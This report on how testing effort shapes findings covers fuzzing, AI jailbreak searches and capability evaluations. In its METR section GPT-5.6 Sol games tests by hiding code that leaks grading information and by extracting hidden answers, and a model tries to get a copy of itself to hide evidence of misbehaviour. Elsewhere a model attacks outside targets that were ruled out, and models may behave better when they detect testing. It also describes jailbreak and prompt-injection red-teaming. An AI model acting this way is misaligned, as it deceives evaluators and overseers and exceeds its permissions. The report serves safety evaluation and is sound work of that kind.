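The comparison is not controlled, because FINN.no changes its software more than 1,000 times a week, so the bounty hunters and the earlier testers were not searching the same system. Vaagland is also an enthusiastic advocate of bounties. The company still buys penetration tests, because its methods other than bounties find fewer flaws but often different types.

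### More machines running the same search

Fuzzing, unlike a bug bounty, can increase the effort spent looking for bugs without adding people. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) investigated what happens when more machines run the same fuzzer. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

The study simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs, so that a flaw found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and spend no time on coordination. In practice, the same discoveries would take more machine time.

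Each time the number of machines doubled, the search found roughly the same number of additional flaws. If each doubling adds one flaw to a day's search, ten extra flaws require 1,024 times as many machines. A team that wanted to find one new flaw every day would have to double its machines daily.

Finding known flaws again takes much less computing power than finding new ones. One machine needed 5 hours 55 minutes to make 166 test runs crash, and 512 machines would have done it in under a minute.

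The discovery model explains both results. As the number of machines doubles repeatedly, the chance of finding a particular flaw stays near zero, then climbs, then levels off near one. The climb comes many doublings later for a hard flaw than for an easy one. If the flaws' detection rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling uncovers about the same number of additional flaws. The total found therefore follows Miller's logarithmic curve, with the number of machines in place of time.

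Böhme and Falk use Google as an example, which had been fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines. In their hypothetical, those machines find nothing new for a month, and Google then uses 100 times as many, or 2.5 million, and finds five critical flaws. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, would find at most five more in a month.

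The rule was not exact. For three of the six programs tested with AFL, each doubling of the number of machines produced fewer new test cases than the one before. With libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, the rate of new test cases unexpectedly rose during three-month runs.

Running a fuzzer on more machines was much less productive than adding researchers appears to have been on HackerOne. Copies of one fuzzer all have the same detection rate for a given flaw, so they mostly repeat each other's work. A new researcher or tool may have a much higher rate for some flaws than any previous one.

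### The surge in recorded flaws in 2026

In 2026 people began using AI tools on a large scale to search for software flaws, and the number of recorded flaws more than doubled. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new 2026 entries in the CVE catalogue, the main public list of software vulnerabilities, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* gives 48,196 for all of 2025. Monthly figures from Google's researchers rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*.

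Forecasts based on earlier years were much too low. In February FIRST (2026), an international association of security response teams, published a median forecast of 59,427 entries for 2026. Its forecast for 2025 had been off by only about 7.5 percent. The 2026 count falls within FIRST's 90 percent interval, but that interval was wide, from 30,012 to 117,673.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new vulnerability entries to searches with AI, but far fewer records name AI as the finder. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, while the US vulnerability database had logged 45,207 flaws by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). The 1,061 is a minimum because finders don't have to say what tools they used. Some of the rise in entries may also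 come from new code or from more people searching.

Many findings never reach the catalogue, or reach it late. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to use AI to find flaws in other organisations' software, but in its mid-year report VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published entries. By 9 November the number had risen to 442, about 0.5 percent of the year's entries.

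Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerability that people discover. The flaws found with AI were not obviously less useful to attackers, who had exploited 14 of the 1,061 (1.3 percent), about the same share as for all flaws.

Böhme and Falk's rule applies only to more of the same search. A developer whose fuzzer had stopped finding new bugs in 2025 could reasonably have expected little from buying more machines, but many flaws may remain that a different method could find.

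In the earlier example of an AI model with 100 flaws, the team has found 35 by day 20 and is finding only 0.8 a day. With the same methods, it would find about 12 more in the next 20 days. If it instead gets a new tool on day 20 that makes the hard flaws ten times easier to find, they become as easy to find as the medium ones. The pace rises to 3.3 a day, and the team finds about 41 flaws in the next 20 days, more than in the first 20.

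## How attack testing of AI safeguards scales with effort

When assessors attack a model's safeguards, they pose as a user who wants help with something the developer forbids, such as making a biological weapon. They sometimes publish how long the attack took. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many requests. OpenAI worries more about these than about single-request tricks because a serious cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Finding a new trick for each exchange would be slow and expensive.

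### Expert hours to a first universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests, using a weakness already public. On the later one, finding one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. By December 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

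The institute also published times for other pairs. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

| Comparison | Quicker case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | More than 10 times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
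| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

A developer could therefore quote either 10 minutes or five hours for the same model, depending on which requests the experts tried. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences and where they use them. For example, some protections cover only biology.

Each time seems to come from a single search, so luck could explain part of the difference. If the time to a first jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, one result of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 276 hours, at 95 percent confidence. Under the same assumption, searches on two equally hard systems would still differ in length by a factor of 42 or more in about 5 percent of pairs. UK AISI also chose which pair to show. The better evidence of progress is that the later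 system required a new attack, while the known weakness still worked on the earlier one.

The 2026 figures are for cyber attack rather than biology. In April, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. In July, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. These results show that experts could still break cyber safeguards within about a working day, but they can't show whether the time for biology has since risen or fallen from seven hours.

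### What a fixed budget can show

Many searches end without a successful attack. In the discovery model, experts who need m hours on average to find one have an exp(−T/m) chance of finding none in T hours. If the average is 40 hours, they have a 61 percent chance of finding none in a 20-hour test.

| Expert hours spent | Finds nothing if the average is 7 hours | If it is 40 hours | If it is 200 hours |
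|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 82% | 96% |
| 20 | 6% | 61% | 90% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 37% | 82% |
| 120 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

To have a 95 percent chance of success, the team needs about three times the average time, or 120 hours for the 40-hour system. That is three weeks for one person, or three eight-hour days for five people.

A learning phase like that of the Gothenburg students would weaken short tests further. If testers spent the first 10 of the 20 hours learning, their chance of finding nothing would rise from 61 to 78 percent.

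The same arithmetic limits what assessors can conclude from a failed search. If they search for T hours without a success, they can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an average time to success shorter than about T/3. A failed 20-hour search rules out an average below about 6.7 hours, so experts might still be able to break the system in seven hours on average.

UK AISI's record gives another way to judge such a result. Suppose assessors start out 95 percent sure that a system has a universal jailbreak that experts would find in 40 hours on average, with a 5 percent chance that it has none within reach. After 20 hours without success, they should still be 92 percent sure that one exists, and after 120 hours, 49 percent sure. The starting figure is a guess, but the jailbreaks found in every earlier system are a good reason to set it high.

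### Hours, skill and access

"No universal jailbreak found" is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were and what they could see. In this invented example, three kinds of tester attack the same safeguards for 20 hours.

| Tester | Average time to a first jailbreak | Chance of finding nothing in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who can see how the safeguards respond | 20 hours | 37% |
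| Expert with ordinary access | 40 hours | 61% |
| Novice with ordinary access | 400 hours | 95% |

All three could truthfully report 20 hours of testing without a jailbreak, but the novice's result would be almost no evidence that the safeguards are strong. UK AISI's short times also don't show how quickly an ordinary criminal would succeed, because UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

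UK AISI's testers have often had much more access than an ordinary user. When they looked for jailbreaks of OpenAI's biology safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and have some defences switched off to test the others separately. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers could see the exact policy wording and immediately learn how the classifiers, which flag forbidden content, had labelled each attempt.

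This access probably shortens the search considerably, though OpenAI and UK AISI have not published times with and without it for the same system. If testers with this access find no successful attack, that is therefore stronger evidence of safety than if testers without it find none in the same number of hours. An attack they do find is weaker evidence that an outsider could succeed.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much it can matter who does the searching. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own searches, which often had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyber attacks. OpenAI then added protections against them. OpenAI does not say how many hours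 the four firms worked, so readers can't tell whether the firms found nothing because of their access, their methods or a small budget.

The number of jailbreaks found also depends on what counts as one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden output on several examples, then tried it on longer cybersecurity tasks. For Astra, it checked how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and whether the model could still do difficult work under attack. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer but makes it incompetent might count under a loose definition but not under a strict one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make the counts easier to compare.

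Computing time is also hard to compare. OpenAI reports 200,000 hours of processor time for one measured part of its automated search on Astra, compared with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6. But the Astra figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

### Two public exercises

Public exercises involve far more people than an expert team, usually with less access. Anthropic ran two in the winter of 2024–25 to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The first was an invitation-only bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could make a protected Claude model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic reported that 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and that nobody succeeded. However, the prototype classifiers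 refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then put a more usable version online from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. It withstood attacks for about five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

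One universal jailbreak is too little data to conclude that the second version was weaker. If both versions had yielded one per 3,700 hours on average, the first exercise would have ended without one about 44 percent of the time.

The total hours also don't show how the participants divided the work. They averaged about 16 hours each in the first exercise and 11 in the second. Under the exponential assumption, the division makes no difference, since 183 people working 16 hours each are as likely to succeed as one person working 3,000. But if a successful attack requires 40 hours of learning first, few participants would have got that far. A crowd also brings a wider mix of methods, which seems to have helped in software bounties. Comparing these thousands of hours with UK AISI's seven hours is therefore risky, even apart from the differences between the systems.

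In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a much larger competition on AI agents. Participants tried to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. The organisers counted about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (roughly 3.3 percent) succeeded.

Because each attempt takes little effort, an attacker can make up for a 3.3 percent success rate by trying many times. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 29 percent of ten-attempt campaigns and 97 percent of hundred-attempt ones. Participants could reuse an attack that had already worked, so the 60,000 successes do not represent 60,000 different flaws.

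Some models resisted attacks better than others, but more capable models were not reliably safer. The AI Security Institute selected attacks from the competition and compared their average success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in success rates.

Gray Swan has since run more competitions. It used 1,810 attacks from the 2026 rounds to test GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which material an agent reads contains malicious instructions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

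Allowing more attempts could raise those figures a lot or not at all, depending on how vulnerability varies across scenarios. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the success rates after 100 attempts would be 45 percent for Astra and 88 percent for Sol. If attacks always succeeded within 15 attempts in some scenarios and never succeeded in the rest, the rates would stay at 8.5 and 27 percent. Gray Swan also estimated the rates for one and ten attempts, which can help to distinguish these cases, so rates for several numbers of attempts are more useful than a single rate.

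### First successes and distinct successes

The time to a first jailbreak measures how quickly an attacker can get past the safeguards. The number of distinct jailbreaks is a better guide to how much the developer has to fix, because two systems can take the same time to jailbreak once but have very different numbers of weaknesses.

Suppose System A has one universal jailbreak, which experts take 10 hours on average to find. System B has ten, and experts take 100 hours on average to find any particular one.

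| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first jailbreak | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Distinct jailbreaks found in 40 hours, on average | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Average time to the next one, after a fix for the first | None left | 11 hours |

An assessor who stops at the first success can't tell System A from System B. One fix would solve the whole problem for System A but gain the developer of System B about an hour. The repeated successes against GPT-5.6 Sol look more like System B, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. UK AISI and OpenAI did not publish the number of distinct jailbreaks or the time each one took, both of which are needed to estimate how many were left.

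Neither measure covers harmful requests the model answers without any attack. UK AISI found some of these requests even in categories the developer was trying to protect. In SecureBio's safeguard tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused slightly more harmless requests, 4.7 percent compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

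### Patching during a test

Developers often fix weaknesses while testing continues, which makes the model safer but spreads the testing hours across several versions of the system. Four private firms attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, while OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response. The final version had much less than a month of testing, though some of the earlier testing still applied because many of the defences stayed the same.

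OpenAI says it dealt with everything the four firms found before launch. It also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. Other jailbreaks could still have remained. If the developer of System B fixes three of its ten jailbreaks, experts would need about 14 hours on average to find a fourth. They would find nothing in a quarter of 20-hour retests, even with seven jailbreaks left.

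Retesting only the old attacks would be even more misleading. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 was serious because it barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10 percent of tasks early in internal testing and on none after OpenAI's fixes. That result shows that OpenAI stopped this attack, but only a new search can show how long an expert would need to find another.

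A fixed set of old attacks can also exaggerate the difference between models. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the high-risk biology tests, the rates were 97.3 percent and 5.8 percent. But OpenAI generated these prompts with attacking models instructed to defeat its earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To better test Astra against new attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also improved in separate tests where attackers could adapt to its answers.

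SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of a repair made partway through an assessment. SecureBio received access on Monday 26 October and sent preliminary findings that Friday. In one SecureBio test, with the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant had rarely refused the harmful requests. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio received the configurations intended for launch on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had them for only the last six of the assessment's 15 weekdays.

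Versions with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so an assessor who could test only the finished product would have missed the weak layer. SecureBio reported the weakness within five days, which gave OpenAI time to repair it before the release on 17 November.

Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a regression in those models' jailbreak resistance and adjusted what the models refuse in high-risk cases in response. Hours spent attacking GPT-6 Astra in the summer were therefore a poor guide to how long its successor would resist attack in November.

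## How test budgets change measured abilities

The harm a jailbreak could do depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Assessors usually measure these abilities separately, often with the safeguards switched off.

A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the ability, or it may have had too few attempts, too few tokens, the wrong tools or a badly configured harness. So if a model's successes are genuine, its score is a lower bound on its ability, and better elicitation can raise the score. A model that cheats can score higher than its abilities justify.

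### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If its true success rate is 30 percent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 83 percent of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 97 percent of the time. But with only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29 percent to almost 100 percent.

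Attempts aren't independent if they share an obstacle. When a harness lacks a necessary tool, for example, every attempt fails, however many are made. The formula can also give too high a figure if p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty, as it may be for Gray Swan's scenarios.

Attempts can also stop being independent when defenders respond to them. Suppose each attempt on a real network has a 30 percent chance of success, and half of the failures alert a security team that shuts the attacker out for good. Even with no other limit on attempts, the attacker would succeed only 46 percent of the time.

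Assessors report the results of repeated attempts in different ways. The security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on one of its test suites and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The number of tasks solved at least once tends to rise with more attempts, while the average success rate doesn't, so a count like 20 of 22 means little without the number of attempts.

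### Tokens per attempt

A model's results also depend on how many tokens assessors let it use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on the same tasks with a range of token budgets. About 8 percent of the institute's narrow cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. On public software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25 percent.

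In March 2026, UK AISI reported that success on cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains four points with each doubling. It would solve about 57 percent with 50 million, but would need a billion to gain another 17 points. UK AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

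The institute found a similar pattern on two longer simulated attacks, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau.

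Böhme and Falk saw much the same when they doubled the number of machines running a fuzzer, and the explanation is similar. UK AISI found that the tokens an AI agent needs for a task grow with the time a skilled person needs. A larger budget therefore lets the agent complete slightly longer tasks, while a small one rules out the longest tasks first. No model the institute tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

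Time horizons, which METR also uses, are especially sensitive to the token budget. UK AISI's version measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to still succeed 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. An assessor who used the lower budget would have underestimated the horizon about sevenfold, and users who can pay for more tokens could exceed that budget.

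A fixed budget can also make progress look slower. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time for that year was also 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about three months at the higher one. Newer models benefited more from extra tokens on average, although they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

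More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds a plateau for models from every release period it examined. METR likewise saw only modest gains beyond about 5 million tokens with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These results may not conflict with UK AISI's, because extra tokens would stop improving scores sooner on a set of shorter tasks. Assessors can check whether extra tokens still help by testing at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the limit of the model's ability.

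### The Zero Energy network

UK AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents the computer systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike The Last Ones, where the builders deliberately left a weak route for models to find, Zero Energy has no planted route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network is meant to test whether models can discover and exploit a route on their own.

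UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models did so the first time the institute used the network. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
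| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. All 12 runs succeeded, which suggests, at 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent under these conditions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even without such changes, a model that succeeds in one run out of 20 has a 54 percent chance of failing 12 runs in a row. An attacker who could make 50 independent runs with that model would have a 92 percent chance of getting in.

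Some test conditions made the network easier to attack than a real one. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they had no login details. Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users whose mistakes they could exploit.

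Thesis9 quotes UK AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for what the models can do on this network as UK AISI had configured it. It is less clearly true of an attack that starts outside a company, because the error put the models partly inside. The starting point made a large difference to how far people got in Rapid7's penetration tests. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

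UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the week before its release. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours each and none took less than 5.3, so together they took at least 124 hours. That is more than the 96 hours in four days, so some runs must have overlapped. UK AISI could test the model this quickly because it had already built the network.

### Harness settings on ARC-AGI-3

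ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in ARC Prize's table of results, but 70.3 percent on the organisation's standard harness, a figure Mowshowitz quotes.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

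ARC Prize published more detail about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it ran with different amounts of reasoning (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

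The model did much better on the adapted harness with no reasoning than on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapted harness was also cheaper at every setting. When the model solved the same game on both, it used 49 percent fewer tokens on the adapted one. An assessor who only increased the reasoning setting on the standard harness would have missed most of this improvement.

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and examined some of its attempts. They found that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's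 output to about a sixth.

OpenAI published this on 29 July, 20 days after the date ARC Prize's table gives for the original score. It also had a strong incentive to look for an explanation, since the low score made its model look bad. An outside assessor with a week of access and no reason to expect a better result could easily have reported the 7.8 percent.

Assessors can use both harnesses for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapted one is the better guide to risk because OpenAI's own products use the same two settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the prominence of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent score. The objection is fair when people compare that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, since the harness had changed as well as the model. On the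 standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement over Sol.

Tools can also change results. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats results from this set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who tried the games had no such help.

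### Long tasks in short windows

METR had too few hard tasks even before it assessed Claude Mythos 5. In spring 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but few tasks in its suite were that long. If a model solves three out of five such tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent, so the assessors can't tell whether the model's 50 percent horizon is above or below that length.

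Running the same five tasks more times would show more precisely how the model does on those five, but not on other tasks of that length. For that, the assessors need new tasks and need to know how long people take to do them. Having three specialists each try 20 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours of work. In the invented example of a week's access, Team A, the better-placed of the two four-person teams, had only 128 person-hours.

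The token budget is harder to plan. UK AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. Those figures don't fit well with the formula it reports, in which token use grows at most in proportion to the time a person needs. If The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours and an agent at least 30 million tokens, a 40-hour task should need about 60 million tokens rather than billions. The institute had not yet published the full analysis, and tasks of the same length varied considerably.

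The difference matters a great deal in a short window. Team A could use about 8.6 billion tokens on the final checkpoint. Team B, which shared its connection and received a late checkpoint, could use about 1.4 billion.

| Tokens per week-long task | Team A's attempts | Team B's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 144 | 24 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 1 |

With a single attempt, Team B could not estimate a success rate at all.

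The running time of each attempt adds another limit. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so a run of that length would have to start within the first 29 hours of a three-day window to finish. Assessors with enough computing power can run many attempts at once, but each one still takes just as long. If a bug ruins the runs on the second day, or the developer sends a new checkpoint, there is no time to repeat them.

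### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR's problem was instead how to score the runs it already had. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR could also read the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for the harness of its coding agent, Codex, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

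METR began running its usual software tasks and found a great deal of cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Of METR's three estimates of the model's 50 percent time horizon, the two lower ones had wide confidence intervals.

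| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

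METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the main outside test contributed little to it.

The assessment focused on ability rather than alignment, but METR also considered the model's conduct. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. That inference is fairly weak, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour could still miss skilful misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if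 later models misbehaved less openly, as they might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-deployment assessment can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The same model would probably have kept cheating on the same tasks, so more running time alone would not have solved the scoring problem. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To get a better estimate, staff would have had to study the runs, close the loopholes, perhaps rewrite the instructions, and then run the tasks again.

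A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a run that produced 5 million tokens of text, or about 3.75 million words. Assessors therefore use automated monitors to pick out suspicious runs, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and read only parts of the rest.

Faster access to a model can make the shortage of analysis time worse. Team A had 128 person-hours for 1,728 attempts, or about four and a half minutes per attempt, while Team B had 64 person-hours for 288 attempts, or about 13 minutes each. If a monitor flagged a tenth of the attempts and a person needed an hour to judge each flagged attempt, Team B would need about 29 hours for this work. Team A would need about 173 hours, 45 more than it had.

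## Rare and concealed behaviour

A model can pass every test because its bad behaviour is very rare, or because it behaves better when it detects a test. More testing slowly improves the chance of finding rare bad behaviour, but it may not help find behaviour that the model conceals during tests.

### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all find no harmful behaviour is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. Assessors who see no harmful event in n tests can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. The same arithmetic limits what they can conclude from a failed jailbreak search.

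After 10,000 clean tests, the rate of harmful events could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that would mean up to 300,000 harmful events. The true number could also be zero, since 3 in 10,000 is only an upper limit. Assessors would need three billion clean tests to lower that limit to one event per billion uses.

Small samples often miss rare behaviour. When UK AISI explicitly ruled out internet access in its simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 samples, according to OpenAI. At that rate, an assessor with 100 samples would have had a 67 percent chance of seeing no attack.

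The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent. In September 2026, OpenAI tested its always-on personal agents, called dots, in 100 simulated runs. Each run delivered 500 emails, including 166 attacks, and no attack succeeded. If every attack email counts as an independent test, there were 16,600 tests and the limit on the success rate is about 0.018 percent. But if the agent handles all the attacks in a run in much the same way, there were effectively only 100 tests, and the limit is 3 percent.

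The limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand harmless answers to chemistry questions are little evidence of how an agent will behave when it works overnight on a company's servers, and they don't show what happens when users actively look for weaknesses. The limit further assumes that assessors notice every harmful event, which is hard if the model hides it.

### Forecasting from near misses

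Assessors can learn more from the same requests by measuring how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the request's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A request that the model nearly always refuses might have a probability of one in a million. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

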